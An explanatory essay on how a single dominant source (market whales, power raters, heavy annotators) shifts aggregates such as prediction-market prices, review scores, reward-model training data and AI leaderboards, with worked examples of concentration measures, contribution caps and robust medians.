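# When one contributor dominates an aggregate of human judgments: prediction markets, rating platforms and AI feedback data

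## How many judgments become one number, and how one source comes to dominate it

An aggregate of human judgments is a single number or ranking computed from many people's opinions, choices or bets. Examples include the price in a prediction market, a restaurant's average star rating, the score that a reward model assigns to a chatbot's answer, and an AI model's place on a public leaderboard. People rely on such numbers because the average of a crowd is often closer to the truth than almost any of its members, an effect researchers call the wisdom of crowds. This happens because individual errors partly cancel, but they cancel much less when a large part of the input comes from one source.

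A source is the person or organisation behind a set of judgments, however many accounts it uses. It is dominant if removing it would noticeably change the aggregate. In markets, the usual candidates are whales, traders whose stake is large enough to move a price alone. On rating platforms, they are power users, who rate or write far more than the typical member. In AI training, they are annotators (people who label or compare outputs) who contributed an unusually large share of the dataset.

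### Four aggregates and what sets a person's weight

On the prediction market Polymarket, people trade shares that pay one dollar if some event happens. The site displays the midpoint between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller will accept. If those prices are 34 and 40 cents, it displays 37 cents, which readers take as a 37% probability. Suppose a trader buys every share on sale at 40 cents, and the next cheapest share costs 44 cents. The midpoint rises to 39 cents, although nobody else has changed their mind. How much money this takes depends on how many shares were on sale at 40 cents. Polymarket sets no limit on the size of a trade and warns that large orders may move the price significantly.

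Under some assumptions about traders, the price is exactly an average weighted by money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derived this for traders who follow the Kelly rule, which means staking the fraction of one's wealth that maximises its long-run growth. A Kelly trader who puts the probability at $p$ when the price is a lower $p_m$ stakes the fraction $(p-p_m)/(1-p_m)$. The two sides of the market balance at

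$$p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i$$

where $w_i$ is trader $i$'s fraction of all the money. If one trader holds 30% of the money and believes 80%, while everyone else believes 50%, the price settles at 59%. Traders who stake only part of the Kelly amount count for correspondingly less, so the weight is really wealth times boldness. The derivation also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is least plausible for a whale.

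Google computes a business's review score as the average of all the ratings on its page, so a source's weight is the number of ratings it posts. If a café has 20 ratings averaging 4.5 stars and one person posts five one-star ratings from five accounts, the score falls to 3.8. Amazon uses "machine-learned models instead of a simple average", according to a help page quoted by SEAmod, a moderator on its seller forum. The models' inputs include the age of a review and whether the purchase was verified. Some reviewers' ratings still count more than others', but outsiders cannot work out how much more.

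A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to score AI outputs, and whose scores they then use to train another model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe for turning these picks into scores. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which each answer $i$ has a score $r_i$ and

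$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, each is equally likely to be preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$ over all comparisons in the dataset. That average has no term for who made each comparison, so each annotator is weighted by the number of labels they supplied.

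Leaderboards often apply the same formula to AI models instead of answers. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks for a vote, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites people to submit as many votes as they like and explains that only votes on anonymous models count. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the board, and the fit reweights the data so that the choice of which models to pair does not bias the scores. This reweighting applies to models, not voters. The example code in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking package, loads three columns for the two models and the winner, so a fit on those columns gives 500 votes from one person the same weight as 500 votes from 500 people.

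### Share and influence

A source's share is the fraction of all judgments, or of all money staked, that comes from it. Its influence is how far the aggregate moves when someone removes or changes its input. A source can have a large share and no influence, although people often confuse the two.

Take a dataset of 10,000 labels in which one annotator gives 3,000 and 70 others give 100 each. Suppose first that the labels are quality scores from 0 to 100 and that the developer takes their mean. If a source has share $s$ and its average score is $x$, while everyone else's labels average $m$, then its presence moves the mean by

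$$s\,(x-m).$$

An annotator's influence on the mean is their share of the labels multiplied by the difference between their average score and everyone else's. If the heavy annotator, with 30% of the labels, scores 10 points higher than the rest on average, the mean rises by 3 points. An annotator with 1% of the labels would have to differ by 300 points to move the mean as much, which the scale does not allow. If the heavy annotator's average matches the rest, deleting all 3,000 of their labels leaves the mean unchanged.

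Now suppose the labels are comparisons between a long answer and a short one. The 70 ordinary annotators prefer the short answer 60% of the time, which gives it 4,200 of their 7,000 votes. On their labels alone, the Bradley-Terry fit puts the long answer 0.41 below the short one. If the heavy annotator has the same preference, the gap stays at 0.41. But if the heavy annotator always picks the long answer, it wins 5,800 of the 10,000 comparisons and scores 0.32 above the short one. A model trained on those scores would learn to write long answers, even though the ordinary annotators more often prefer short ones. This case is extreme, but Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, lists verbosity among the common biases in preference labels.

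When a reward model is trained, the influence of each label also depends on how much it disagrees with the model's prediction. Each comparison pushes on the gap between the two responses' scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model already assigns to the annotator's choice. If that probability is 0.95, the strength is 0.05. The opposite choice would have a strength of 0.95, nineteen times as large. Three thousand labels that the model already predicts well therefore leave the fit mostly unchanged.

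Econometricians make a similar distinction for clusters, which are groups of observations that belong together, such as all the records from one state. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) uses "leverage" for a cluster's potential to change an estimate if it is omitted, and "influence" for the change that omitting it actually produces. Leverage is close to share, but it also depends on what the observations are about. An annotator who gave only 1% of all labels may have given every label on tax questions, in which case the reward model learns about tax almost entirely from that annotator's opinions.

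### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top share, the share of the largest source. In the dataset above it is 30%. It doesn't measure the size of the second-largest source or of the tail.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, accounts for every person's contribution. It is the average absolute difference between two people's contributions, divided by twice the average contribution. It ranges from 0, when everyone contributes equally, to nearly 1, when one person in a large group contributes everything. For the 71 annotators it is 0.29, which would be fairly equal for an income distribution.

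The third measure is the effective number of sources: 1 divided by the sum of squared shares. The sum itself has a long history in competition law. The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page explains it for a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose squares add up to 2,600, or 0.26 in fractions. The inverse is 3.8, so the four firms are as concentrated as 3.8 equal ones would be. Ecologists count species in the same way and political scientists count parties. For the annotators the sum is

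$$0.3^2 + 70 \times 0.01^2 = 0.09 + 0.007 = 0.097,$$

and its inverse is 10.3. Seventy-one people count as about ten. Nearly all of the sum comes from one person.

The three measures can disagree badly, as these four ways of dividing up 10,000 labels show. The last column, calculated below, gives the typical error in the mean when bias varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points.

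| Who gives the labels | Top share | Gini | Effective number | Error from who was asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 people, equally | 1.4% | 0 | 71 | 1.2 points |
| One gives 3,000, 70 give 100 each | 30% | 0.29 | 10.3 | 3.1 points |
| 2 people, 5,000 each | 50% | 0 | 2 | 7.1 points |
| 500 give 19 each, 500 give 1 each | 0.19% | 0.45 | 552 | 0.4 points |

The effective number is a better guide to dominance than the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality among contributors but doesn't account for how few there are. The Gini coefficient is highest in the last row, where no one has much influence, and zero in the third, where two people each decide half the result.

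### Why more labels do not average out one person's bias

Each label contains two kinds of error. One is noise specific to the label: the annotator misread an answer, or clicked in haste. The other is the annotator's own leaning, which is present in every label they give. Write $\sigma_b$ for the standard deviation of leanings across people, $\sigma_e$ for that of label noise, and $N$ for the number of labels. If all of these errors are independent and the leanings average out to zero in the wider population, the mean has variance

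$$\sigma_b^2 \sum_i s_i^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}.$$

The second term shrinks with every new label, while the first depends only on how the labels are divided among people. With $\sigma_b = 10$, the first term is $100 \times 0.097 = 9.7$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Equal shares among the same 71 people would give 1.2 points. By comparison, even label noise with a standard deviation of 30 points per label adds an error of only 0.3 points over 10,000 labels.

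Suppose the heavy annotator labels another 3,000 items. The dataset grows to 13,000 labels, and the error due to label noise falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26 points. But the annotator's share rises to 46%, and the error due to the choice of annotators rises from 3.1 to 4.7 points, so the estimate is worse even though the developer paid for more data.

Ordinary error bars would not reveal this, because they treat the 10,000 labels as independent and would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, a tenth of the true figure. Cluster-robust standard errors, with each annotator as one cluster, are meant to correct this, but they work poorly when clusters are very unequal. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for practitioners, analyzes a dataset with 765 clusters whose effective number, on a related definition, is 10 to 12 times smaller. According to *The Elephant in the Cluster* (2024),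 the standard approximations break down when a single cluster holds half of all observations.

The formula rests on two doubtful assumptions, that everybody is equally reliable and that their leanings are independent. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives the general variance as $\mathbf{y}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector of people's weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their errors. It also gives the weights that minimise this variance. When errors are independent, these weights are inversely proportional to each person's error variance, so a 30% share can be exactly right. For the heavy annotator to deserve thirty times the weight of each colleague, their error variance must be a thirtieth as large, which means a typical leaning of 1.8 points against the others' 10. That is demanding, but not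 absurd if the heavy annotator is an expert and the others are not.

Annotators who follow the same instruction document for the same vendor probably share some leanings. If the correlation between any two people's leanings is 0.2, the error from the choice of people is 5.3 points with the unequal shares and 4.6 with equal ones. Equalizing the shares then reduces the error only slightly, because most of it comes from leanings the group shares. In cases like this, the effective number of sources is an upper limit on the diversity of the input, and the actual diversity may be much lower.

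### Mean and median

On an unlimited scale, any source with a share above zero can move the mean to any value by giving extreme enough values. On a scale from 0 to 100, a source with a 30% share can move it by up to 30 points. The Kelly market price is a mean of beliefs. A Bradley-Terry fit to a single pair is also a mean, because it is the fraction of votes for one side, expressed on a different scale.

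The median, the value with half of the labels on either side, depends less than the mean on how large one annotator's errors are. Suppose the other 70 annotators' scores follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the heavy annotator always scores far too high. The heavy annotator's 3,000 labels then all lie above the median, so the 5,000 labels below it come from the other annotators' 7,000, which puts the median at the 71st percentile of their scores. That is 5.7 points too high whether the heavy annotator overshoots by 20 points or by 80, while the mean would be 6 points too high in the first case and 24 in the second.

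For smaller disagreements, the median moves more than the mean. If the heavy annotator overshoots by 10 points, the mean moves by 3 points and the median by 5.7. The median therefore limits the damage but does not reduce it in every case, and the limit rises with the source's share. At 49% of the labels, the heavy annotator could shift the median by about 21 points. Above half, there is no limit, because the middle label is always one of theirs. Statisticians call the share at which an estimate loses all protection its breakdown point, which is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

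### When a larger crowd does not help

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when a large crowd outweighs any single member. In their model, each person starts with a noisy signal about some true value, then repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions. Under mild conditions, everyone ends up with the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the original signals. Golub and Jackson call a person's weight in that average their influence, which is called a share above. They proved that the final opinion converges to the truth as the society grows if and only if the largest of these weights shrinks to zero.

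They assume that the signals are independent, that each has the true value as its mean, that all lie within a fixed range, and that each signal's variance is at least some fixed positive number. Because the weights add up to one, the sum of their squares is at most the largest weight and at least the square of the largest weight. The variance of the average therefore approaches zero if and only if the largest weight does.

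Recruiting more people helps little unless it dilutes the largest contributor's share. In the annotation example, suppose the number of ordinary annotators grows from 70 to 7,000. If the heavy annotator still supplies 30% of the labels, the error from which annotators were asked falls only from 3.1 points to 3.0. If the heavy annotator stops at 3,000 labels instead, their share drops to 0.4% and the error falls to 0.13 points.

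Golub and Jackson also showed that a small group can do the same harm as one person. A society does not converge to the truth if, however large it grows, everyone else gives a group of limited size at least a fixed amount of attention, directly or indirectly. A single annotation company that supplies a constant share of every dataset is comparable to such a group, to the extent that its workers lean the same way.

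The theorem concerns a limit, so it gives no threshold at which a share becomes too large for a crowd of a given size. It also makes the strong assumption that every signal is right on average. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) cites empirical studies suggesting that individual estimates are typically biased. The crowd's total squared error is then its variance plus the square of its collective bias, and spreading the weight evenly does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If the heavy contributor is the least biased, spreading the weight evenly can make the estimate worse.

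The main views on how much influence one source should have differ over these assumptions. One is that influence should depend on stake and effort, because people who risk more money or do more work tend to know more. Another is that every source's influence should have a fixed limit, such as a cap on the number of labels from one annotator, because whoever runs the system usually cannot tell in advance who is reliable. A third is that sources should earn influence through a record of accuracy, which requires some way of checking who was right. The most radical view is that the judgments should not go into one pool at all, because where people disagree about values there may be no single true score for their errors to average out to.

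## The case for letting stake and effort set influence

Some people think a whale's large weight in a price helps make the price accurate. The economist Robin Hanson gives the basic argument in *Futarchy*, a proposal for governments to choose policies by betting market. Anyone who wants a say in a market has to risk money, so people who know they are not experts stay out, and those who wrongly think they are experts eventually lose their money and leave. Anyone who notices a bias in the price can profit by trading against it.

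### Why people who risk more may know more

In *Why prediction markets work*, Siemroth (2014) models traders who start with an opinion and some money, then decide how much research to do before betting. Research takes the same effort however much a trader stakes, but its benefit grows with the stake. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if right, and research that takes $5,000 worth of effort would raise a trader's chance of picking the right side by 5 percentage points. A trader with $1,000 can buy 2,000 shares, so the research adds $100 to the expected payout. For a trader with $1 million, it adds $100,000. Only the richer trader does the research, and that trader's bet also carries a thousand times the weight.

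In one of Siemroth's numerical examples, the event will happen, but traders' initial opinions centre on 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Without research, the price is 0.50. With research, it is 0.51 if every trader has half a unit of money, 0.57 with one unit and 0.87 with five. The traders are equally rich, so the example shows the benefit of higher stakes rather than of concentrated ones.

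Siemroth concludes that weighting by stake improves on equal weighting unless traders with larger stakes start out with less accurate opinions. In the model, however, traders whose opinions are far from the price have the least reason to do research, because they already expect a large profit and doubt that evidence would change their minds. A very large bet may therefore come from careful research or from a conviction so strong that the trader saw no point in research.

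### How a mistaken bet can make a price more accurate

If a whale (a trader who bets very large sums) is wrong, other traders can profit by betting the other way. An early Polymarket investor made this argument in 2024, after one trader had used four accounts to bet $28 million on Donald Trump (Lake, 2024, *Polymarket says one French whale is responsible for the lion's share*).

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that even someone who deliberately tries to distort a price can make it more accurate on average. In their model, a manipulator is willing to lose money to move the market price toward a target. Other traders know the manipulator exists but are unsure of the target.

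If other traders expect a manipulator to push the price up by 5 cents, they allow for it, and the expected part of the push has no effect. The unexpected part remains, because the manipulator may actually want 10 cents or none. The manipulator's trades have no connection to facts about the event, so in a chapter of *Information Markets* Hanson calls a manipulator "just another kind of noise trader", meaning someone who trades for reasons other than information.

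Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, which shows why noise need not hurt accuracy. In its simplest version, one informed trader knows what a share is worth, others trade at random, and a market maker who sees only the total order sets the price at the best estimate. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of the share's value and $\sigma_u$ that of the random trades. The informed trader's expected profit is

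$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_v\,\sigma_u,$$

and the price removes half of the variance in the value, whatever $\sigma_u$ is. If the random trades double in size, the informed trader can hide orders twice as large among them. The price is then as accurate as before, but knowing the truth pays twice as much. If information costs money, more people will now buy it, and accuracy improves.

Recent evidence suggests that uninformed traders do help pay for informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange. Traders systematically bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Their losses offset what market makers lose to better-informed traders, so the gap between buying and selling prices is only modestly wider where informed trading is heavier. This supports one step of the argument but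 does not establish that manipulators make prices more accurate.

The result also averages over all the targets a manipulator might have. Hanson grants in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, a manipulator who buys more raises the price more. So a particular whale can still distort a particular price, even if the possibility of whales makes prices better in general.

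The other traders must also be willing to bet enough. The first version of the model, in Hanson and Oprea's *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumed that traders are indifferent to risk. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) criticised this assumption as unrealistic. In *Information Markets*, Hanson argues that noise does no harm if the amounts traded are small compared with traders' combined risk tolerance. This condition is most likely to fail when the noise comes from a whale. If a whale buys $10 million of shares at 60 cents, the traders on the other side must put up $6.7 million, all of which they lose if the event happens.

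Siemroth points out that Hanson and Oprea also put no limit on traders' budgets and assume that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator cares about the price. A whale can hide how much they care by using several accounts. Hanson himself allows an exception, since errors may be largest when they matter most. Terrorists, for example, might distort a market on attacks more when they plan a large one, so the market could become more accurate on average while missing more of the worst attacks.

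### How betting moves money to accurate traders

Over many bets, a market can also correct the weights themselves. The clearest case is the market of Kelly bettors from the first section, whose wealth-weighted price follows from how much each trader stakes. A trader with a fraction $w_i$ of all the money, whose belief $p_i$ is above the price $p_m$, stakes $(p_i-p_m)/(1-p_m)$ of their wealth. Each share costs $p_m$, so the number of shares they buy is

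$$q_i = \frac{w_i\,(p_i-p_m)}{p_m(1-p_m)}.$$

For a trader whose belief is below the price, the same formula gives a negative number, meaning they sell shares. Purchases must equal sales, so the $q_i$ add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone, so it cancels, leaving $\sum_i w_i(p_i-p_m)=0$. Since the $w_i$ add up to one, $p_m = \sum_i w_i p_i$.

Suppose a market holds $100. One trader has $40 and thinks the event has a probability of 0.7, while the others have $60 and think it is 0.5. The price is $0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.5=0.58$. The large trader stakes 0.12/0.42, or 28.6%, of their wealth, so they spend $11.43 on 19.7 shares. If the event happens, each share pays $1 and the trader ends up with $48.28, or 48% of the money. If it does not, they have $28.57 left, or 29%.

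In general, a trader's new share is $w_i\,p_i/p_m$ if the event happens and $w_i\,(1-p_i)/(1-p_m)$ if it does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed outcome under that hypothesis, then divides by the outcome's overall probability. Here the hypothesis is that trader $i$ is right, and the trader's starting wealth acts as its prior probability.

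Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 bets, the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, although no trader learned anything, because money moved to the traders whose beliefs were closest to that frequency.

They also proved a guarantee that holds for any series of outcomes. Each forecast's score is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower totals are better. The market's total is never more than $\ln(1/w_i)$ worse than trader $i$'s, where $w_i$ is that trader's starting share of the money. For a trader who starts with 1%, the limit is 4.6, about the total score of seven forecasts of 50%. That is a small difference over hundreds of bets, but on a single bet it guarantees almost nothing, because a market price of 1% satisfies it even when the trader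 is certain of the outcome and right.

How quickly a market reduces a mistaken trader's influence depends on how often bets settle. Suppose a trader with 40% of the money keeps assigning a probability of 0.7 to events that happen half the time, while the others correctly assign 0.5. The mistaken trader's share typically takes about 29 settled bets to fall to 5%. That could happen within weeks in sports betting, but would take 116 years if the only bets were on US presidential elections.

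Until then, the whale's weight depends largely on starting wealth, which may come from an inheritance or a business rather than forecasting skill. The proof also assumes that no money enters or leaves the market, whereas a real whale can lose a bet and deposit more. Accuracy doesn't guarantee wealth either, because a good forecaster who stakes everything each time will almost certainly go broke.

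It is also unclear how much wealth weighting improves on a simple average. Siemroth cites a 2003 football-forecasting tournament in which the prices of two prediction markets would have placed sixth and eighth among almost 2,000 entrants. But Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which an unweighted average beat 99.7% of participants. A simple average is clearly hard to beat, though the two contests may not be comparable.

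### Whether the price is an average belief

The wealth-weighted mean depends on how traders size their bets. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit. Each of them stakes their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs and the price is $\pi$, a dollar buys $1/\pi$ "yes" shares or $1/(1-\pi)$ "no" shares. The two sides balance only when

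$$\pi = P(\text{belief} > \pi).$$

A price of 0.75 then means that 75% of traders put the probability above 0.75. The mean belief of all traders could be anywhere between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi-\pi^2$, which is 56% to 94%. The low end occurs if the other 25% think the event is impossible, and the high end if the 75% are all certain of it. If budgets and beliefs are related, the same formula applies to dollars instead of traders.

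A whale's influence depends on how traders respond to risk as well as on its share of the money. Suppose a whale has 40% of the money and believes the probability is 0.7, while everyone else believes it is 0.5. In Manski's market the price is 0.50, because at that price the others are indifferent and will sell the whale as many shares as it wants. With 60% of the money, the whale would raise the price to 0.60. If traders bet by the Kelly rule instead, the two prices are 0.58 and 0.62.

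Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked an extreme case. If traders follow the Kelly betting rule, the price equals their mean belief exactly. For other risk-averse traders, the price is typically within one percentage point of the mean when beliefs span 10 points, though the gap grows when beliefs are more spread out. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* reaches the same conclusion for realistic levels of risk aversion. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied that supporters of prediction markets had claimed only that prices predict well, which Manski did not dispute.

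These replies mostly succeed in defending prices as summaries of traders' beliefs, but they do not show that richer traders deserve more weight. Wolfers and Zitzewitz say only that a wealth-weighted mean may be more accurate if accurate traders have become wealthier. Manski suggested asking random samples of people for their probabilities and paying them for accuracy, which would separate influence from wealth and reveal how far people disagree. A price of 0.58 looks the same whether everyone believes 58% or one whale believes 70%. In *Prediction Laundering*, a study of Polymarket that included 27 interviews, Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) criticise the site for hiding this difference behind an appearance of consensus.

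### The case for a few skilled annotators

AI developers have a similar argument for collecting many labels from a few people, based on selection and training instead of money. OpenAI took this approach for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its researchers tested candidates partly on how well they agreed with the researchers' own labels, and hired those who did well. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, notes that OpenAI used 40 contractors and revised their guidelines during the project. The survey found no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

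One benefit is consistency, because a small team can discuss hard cases and apply the same rule to all of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) warns that noisy feedback can significantly worsen the trained model, and that unclear instructions can bias it systematically. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes selecting the best-performing labelers, for example those with high agreement, as "super raters". In *Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for several kinds of media, a small group of PhD students did the annotation. The team took extensive measures to keep the labels consistent. The annotators' Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. The team also argues that its design limits the problems that the annotators' lack of demographic diversity could cause.

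Letting one annotator give many labels also lowers the training cost per label. Suppose each annotator needs 10 hours of paid training and then takes 5 minutes per label. In the dataset of 10,000 labels, an annotator who gives 100 spends more time training than labelling, and each label takes 11 minutes of paid time. If an annotator gives 3,000, each label takes 5.2 minutes. The developer could spend the savings on better training, and the heavy annotator may also improve with practice.

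How much consistency helps depends on what the labels are for. In the first section's example, the choice of annotators added an error of 3.1 points to the mean score and label noise added only 0.3, so halving the noise would hardly matter. But a reward model has to learn many distinctions. If the developer spreads the 10,000 labels evenly over 100 topics, each topic gets 100 labels, and noise adds an error of 3 points to each topic's mean. Halving the noise then cuts the total error from 4.3 points to 3.5, even though the heavy annotator still gives 30% of the labels.

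Agreement is a weaker reason to trust a small team, since people can agree because they share a bias. When researchers hire annotators who agree with them, they may be selecting for skill if the questions are factual, but they may just be selecting people like themselves if the questions are about taste or values. *Omni-Reward* also discarded 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on a preferred answer. Some were probably unclear, but others may have been cases where reasonable people differ.

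The incentives that might justify giving a large trader more influence are mostly missing from a labelling dataset. A developer who pays by the label pays the same for wrong labels as for right ones, so an annotator who gives 3,000 labels has no more reason to be accurate than one who gives 100. Other annotators earn nothing by finding the heavy annotator's mistakes and labelling against them. There is also no settlement to reduce an inaccurate annotator's influence. The trader with 40% of the money falls to 29% after one wrong bet, but the annotator with 30% of the labels keeps that share however many are wrong, unless the developer checks.

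## The case for a fixed limit on every source

Supporters of fixed limits want a guarantee that no single person can do much harm, because a developer usually cannot tell in advance which heavy contributor is wrong. Position limits in markets and daily vote limits on leaderboards rest on the same reasoning. The guarantee has a drawback, usually the loss of some information from honest contributors. For several kinds of limit, researchers have proved how large that loss must be.

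### Capping the number of labels

The simplest limit is a contribution cap, a maximum number of judgments from any one source. In the dataset of 10,000 labels, a cap of 100 removes 2,900 of the heavy annotator's 3,000 labels and leaves 7,100, so each of the 71 annotators has a share of about 1.4%. On a scale from 0 to 100, no annotator can move the mean by more than about 1.4 points, down from 30 before the cap.

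The drawback is more label noise, because the mean rests on fewer labels. In the table, the assumed standard deviation of annotators' leanings is again 10 points. The assumed standard deviation of label noise is 50 points per label, the most that a scale from 0 to 100 allows.

| Cap per annotator | Labels kept | Heavy annotator's share | Error from who was asked | Error from label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
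| None | 10,000 | 30% | 3.1 points | 0.50 points |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 12.5% | 1.6 points | 0.56 points |
| 500 | 7,500 | 6.7% | 1.3 points | 0.58 points |
| 100 | 7,100 | 1.4% | 1.2 points | 0.59 points |
| 50 | 3,550 | 1.4% | 1.2 points | 0.84 points |

A cap of 100 labels per contributor adds 0.09 points of noise and removes 1.9 points of the other error. A cap of 500 works nearly as well, so the limit does not have to give everyone an equal share. Lowering the cap below 100 removes the same proportion of each contributor's remaining labels, so it adds noise without changing the shares.

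The cap does harm when the heavy annotator is much more accurate than the others. If this annotator has no leaning at all and the others' leanings are as before, the error from the choice of annotators is 0.8 points without the cap and 1.2 points with it, because the cap shifts weight from a good judge to worse ones. The cap starts to reduce the error when the heavy annotator's typical leaning exceeds about 2.8 points, compared with 10 for the others. In this example the cap adds at most about 0.3 points of error, but it removes 1.9 if the heavy annotator is like everyone else and more if they are worse. A developer who doesn't know which case applies has good reason to use the cap.

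A cap can increase error when a reward model has to learn many separate things from the same labels. With 100 topics and label noise of 30 points, as in the previous section, the cap still reduces the error on each topic from 4.3 points to 3.8. But with 500 topics there are only 20 labels on each, and if no ordinary annotator gives more than one of them, the cap raises the error from 7.6 points to 8.4. The loss is greater if only the heavy annotator labelled a subject such as tax, because the cap may remove most of what the model could have learned about it.

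Setting the cap before collecting the labels avoids much of this loss. The developer can hire 29 more people to give 100 labels each, which restores the dataset to 10,000 labels and lowers the error due to who was asked to 1.0 points. Training them takes 290 paid hours, at the 10 hours per person assumed earlier.

### Whether a cap adds bias or removes it

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, studied caps for a different purpose, differential privacy, which guarantees that nobody can tell with much confidence from a published result whether a particular person's data went into it. To provide this guarantee, the publisher adds enough random noise to hide the largest contributor. A lower cap therefore reduces the noise needed but discards more data.

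Their simplest case is publishing a sum. If person $i$ contributes $x_i$ and the cap is $T$, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\,x_i - T),$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The first term is the noise and the second is what the cap discards. Suppose a company wants to publish the number of labels in the running example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A cap of 3,000 discards nothing, but the noise needed to hide 3,000 labels gives a bound of 6,000 on a true total of 10,000. With a cap of 100, the noise contributes 200 and the missing labels 2,900, for a total of 3,100. With a cap of 50, the bound rises again to 6,550. The best cap is the contribution ranked $1/\varepsilon$ from the top, rounded up, which here is the second largest.

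A common rule of thumb is to cap each source's contribution at the median. Amin and colleagues tested this rule by estimating the total number of ratings in MovieLens, a dataset of 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users. Neither a cap at the median nor one at the 95th percentile worked well at every level of privacy.

For a trained model, they proved a bound that accounts for three sources of error. These are the noise added for privacy, the sampling error, which grows as the cap discards data, and the bias that arises because the capped data no longer resemble the original. The bias disappears if everyone's data are alike, but highly active users often behave differently from occasional ones.

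Collecting more data does not necessarily help. If one person keeps supplying 30% of a growing dataset, the publisher must either add enough noise to hide 30% of the data or keep discarding most of what that person supplies. Amin and colleagues suspect that no method can avoid this trade-off, but left the question open. *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* gives a related proof that no algorithm for estimating averages can have low bias, low variance and low privacy loss for every distribution.

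The goal in these analyses is to estimate properties of the data as collected. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) likewise estimates the mean over all records, so a person with 3,000 records counts thirty times as much as one with 100. A developer may instead want to know what people in general prefer. If the heavy annotator scores 10 points above the rest, a cap of 100 lowers the mean by 2.9 points. That change is an error if the goal is to describe the dataset, but if the goal is to learn what the public prefers and the other 70 annotators are typical of the public, the cap removes nearly all of a 3-point error.

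The right target depends on the use. A film site that wants to predict next month's viewing may want heavy viewers to count more, since they do more of the viewing. Working longer shifts seems a weaker reason to give an annotator's opinion about good answers more weight.

### Limiting how far one person can move a score

A cap limits a person's share, but the developer may prefer to limit influence directly, for example by averaging each person's labels and taking the median of the 71 averages. A heavy annotator who always scores far too high then shifts the result by only about 0.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the median of all the labels.

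This protection disappears when few people have rated an item. If a video has a single rating, that rating is both the mean and the median, so one person can give the video any score they like. A large platform has many such items, and an attacker can look for them.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee that also covers these items. A voting system is *L*-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter's input changes each item's score by at most $L$. Ten dishonest voters can then change a score by at most $10L$, even if nobody else has rated the item. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median has this property for any value of $L$.

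The quadratically regularised median does. Given ratings $\theta_n$ for an item, it is the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|.$$

The second term alone would give the ordinary median. In it, each voter pulls the score toward their own rating with one unit of force, however extreme the rating. The first term pulls the score back toward zero with a force of $z/L$, which grows by one unit for every $L$ the score moves. One voter can therefore move the score by at most $L$.

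With $L=0.1$, a single rating of 50 produces a score of 0.1. If $n$ voters all give the same positive rating $\theta$, the score is $nL$ or $\theta$, whichever is smaller. It therefore takes ten voters who agree on a rating of 1 to produce a score of 1, or a hundred if the platform lowers $L$ to 0.01. With fewer voters, the score is lower than the rating they all gave.

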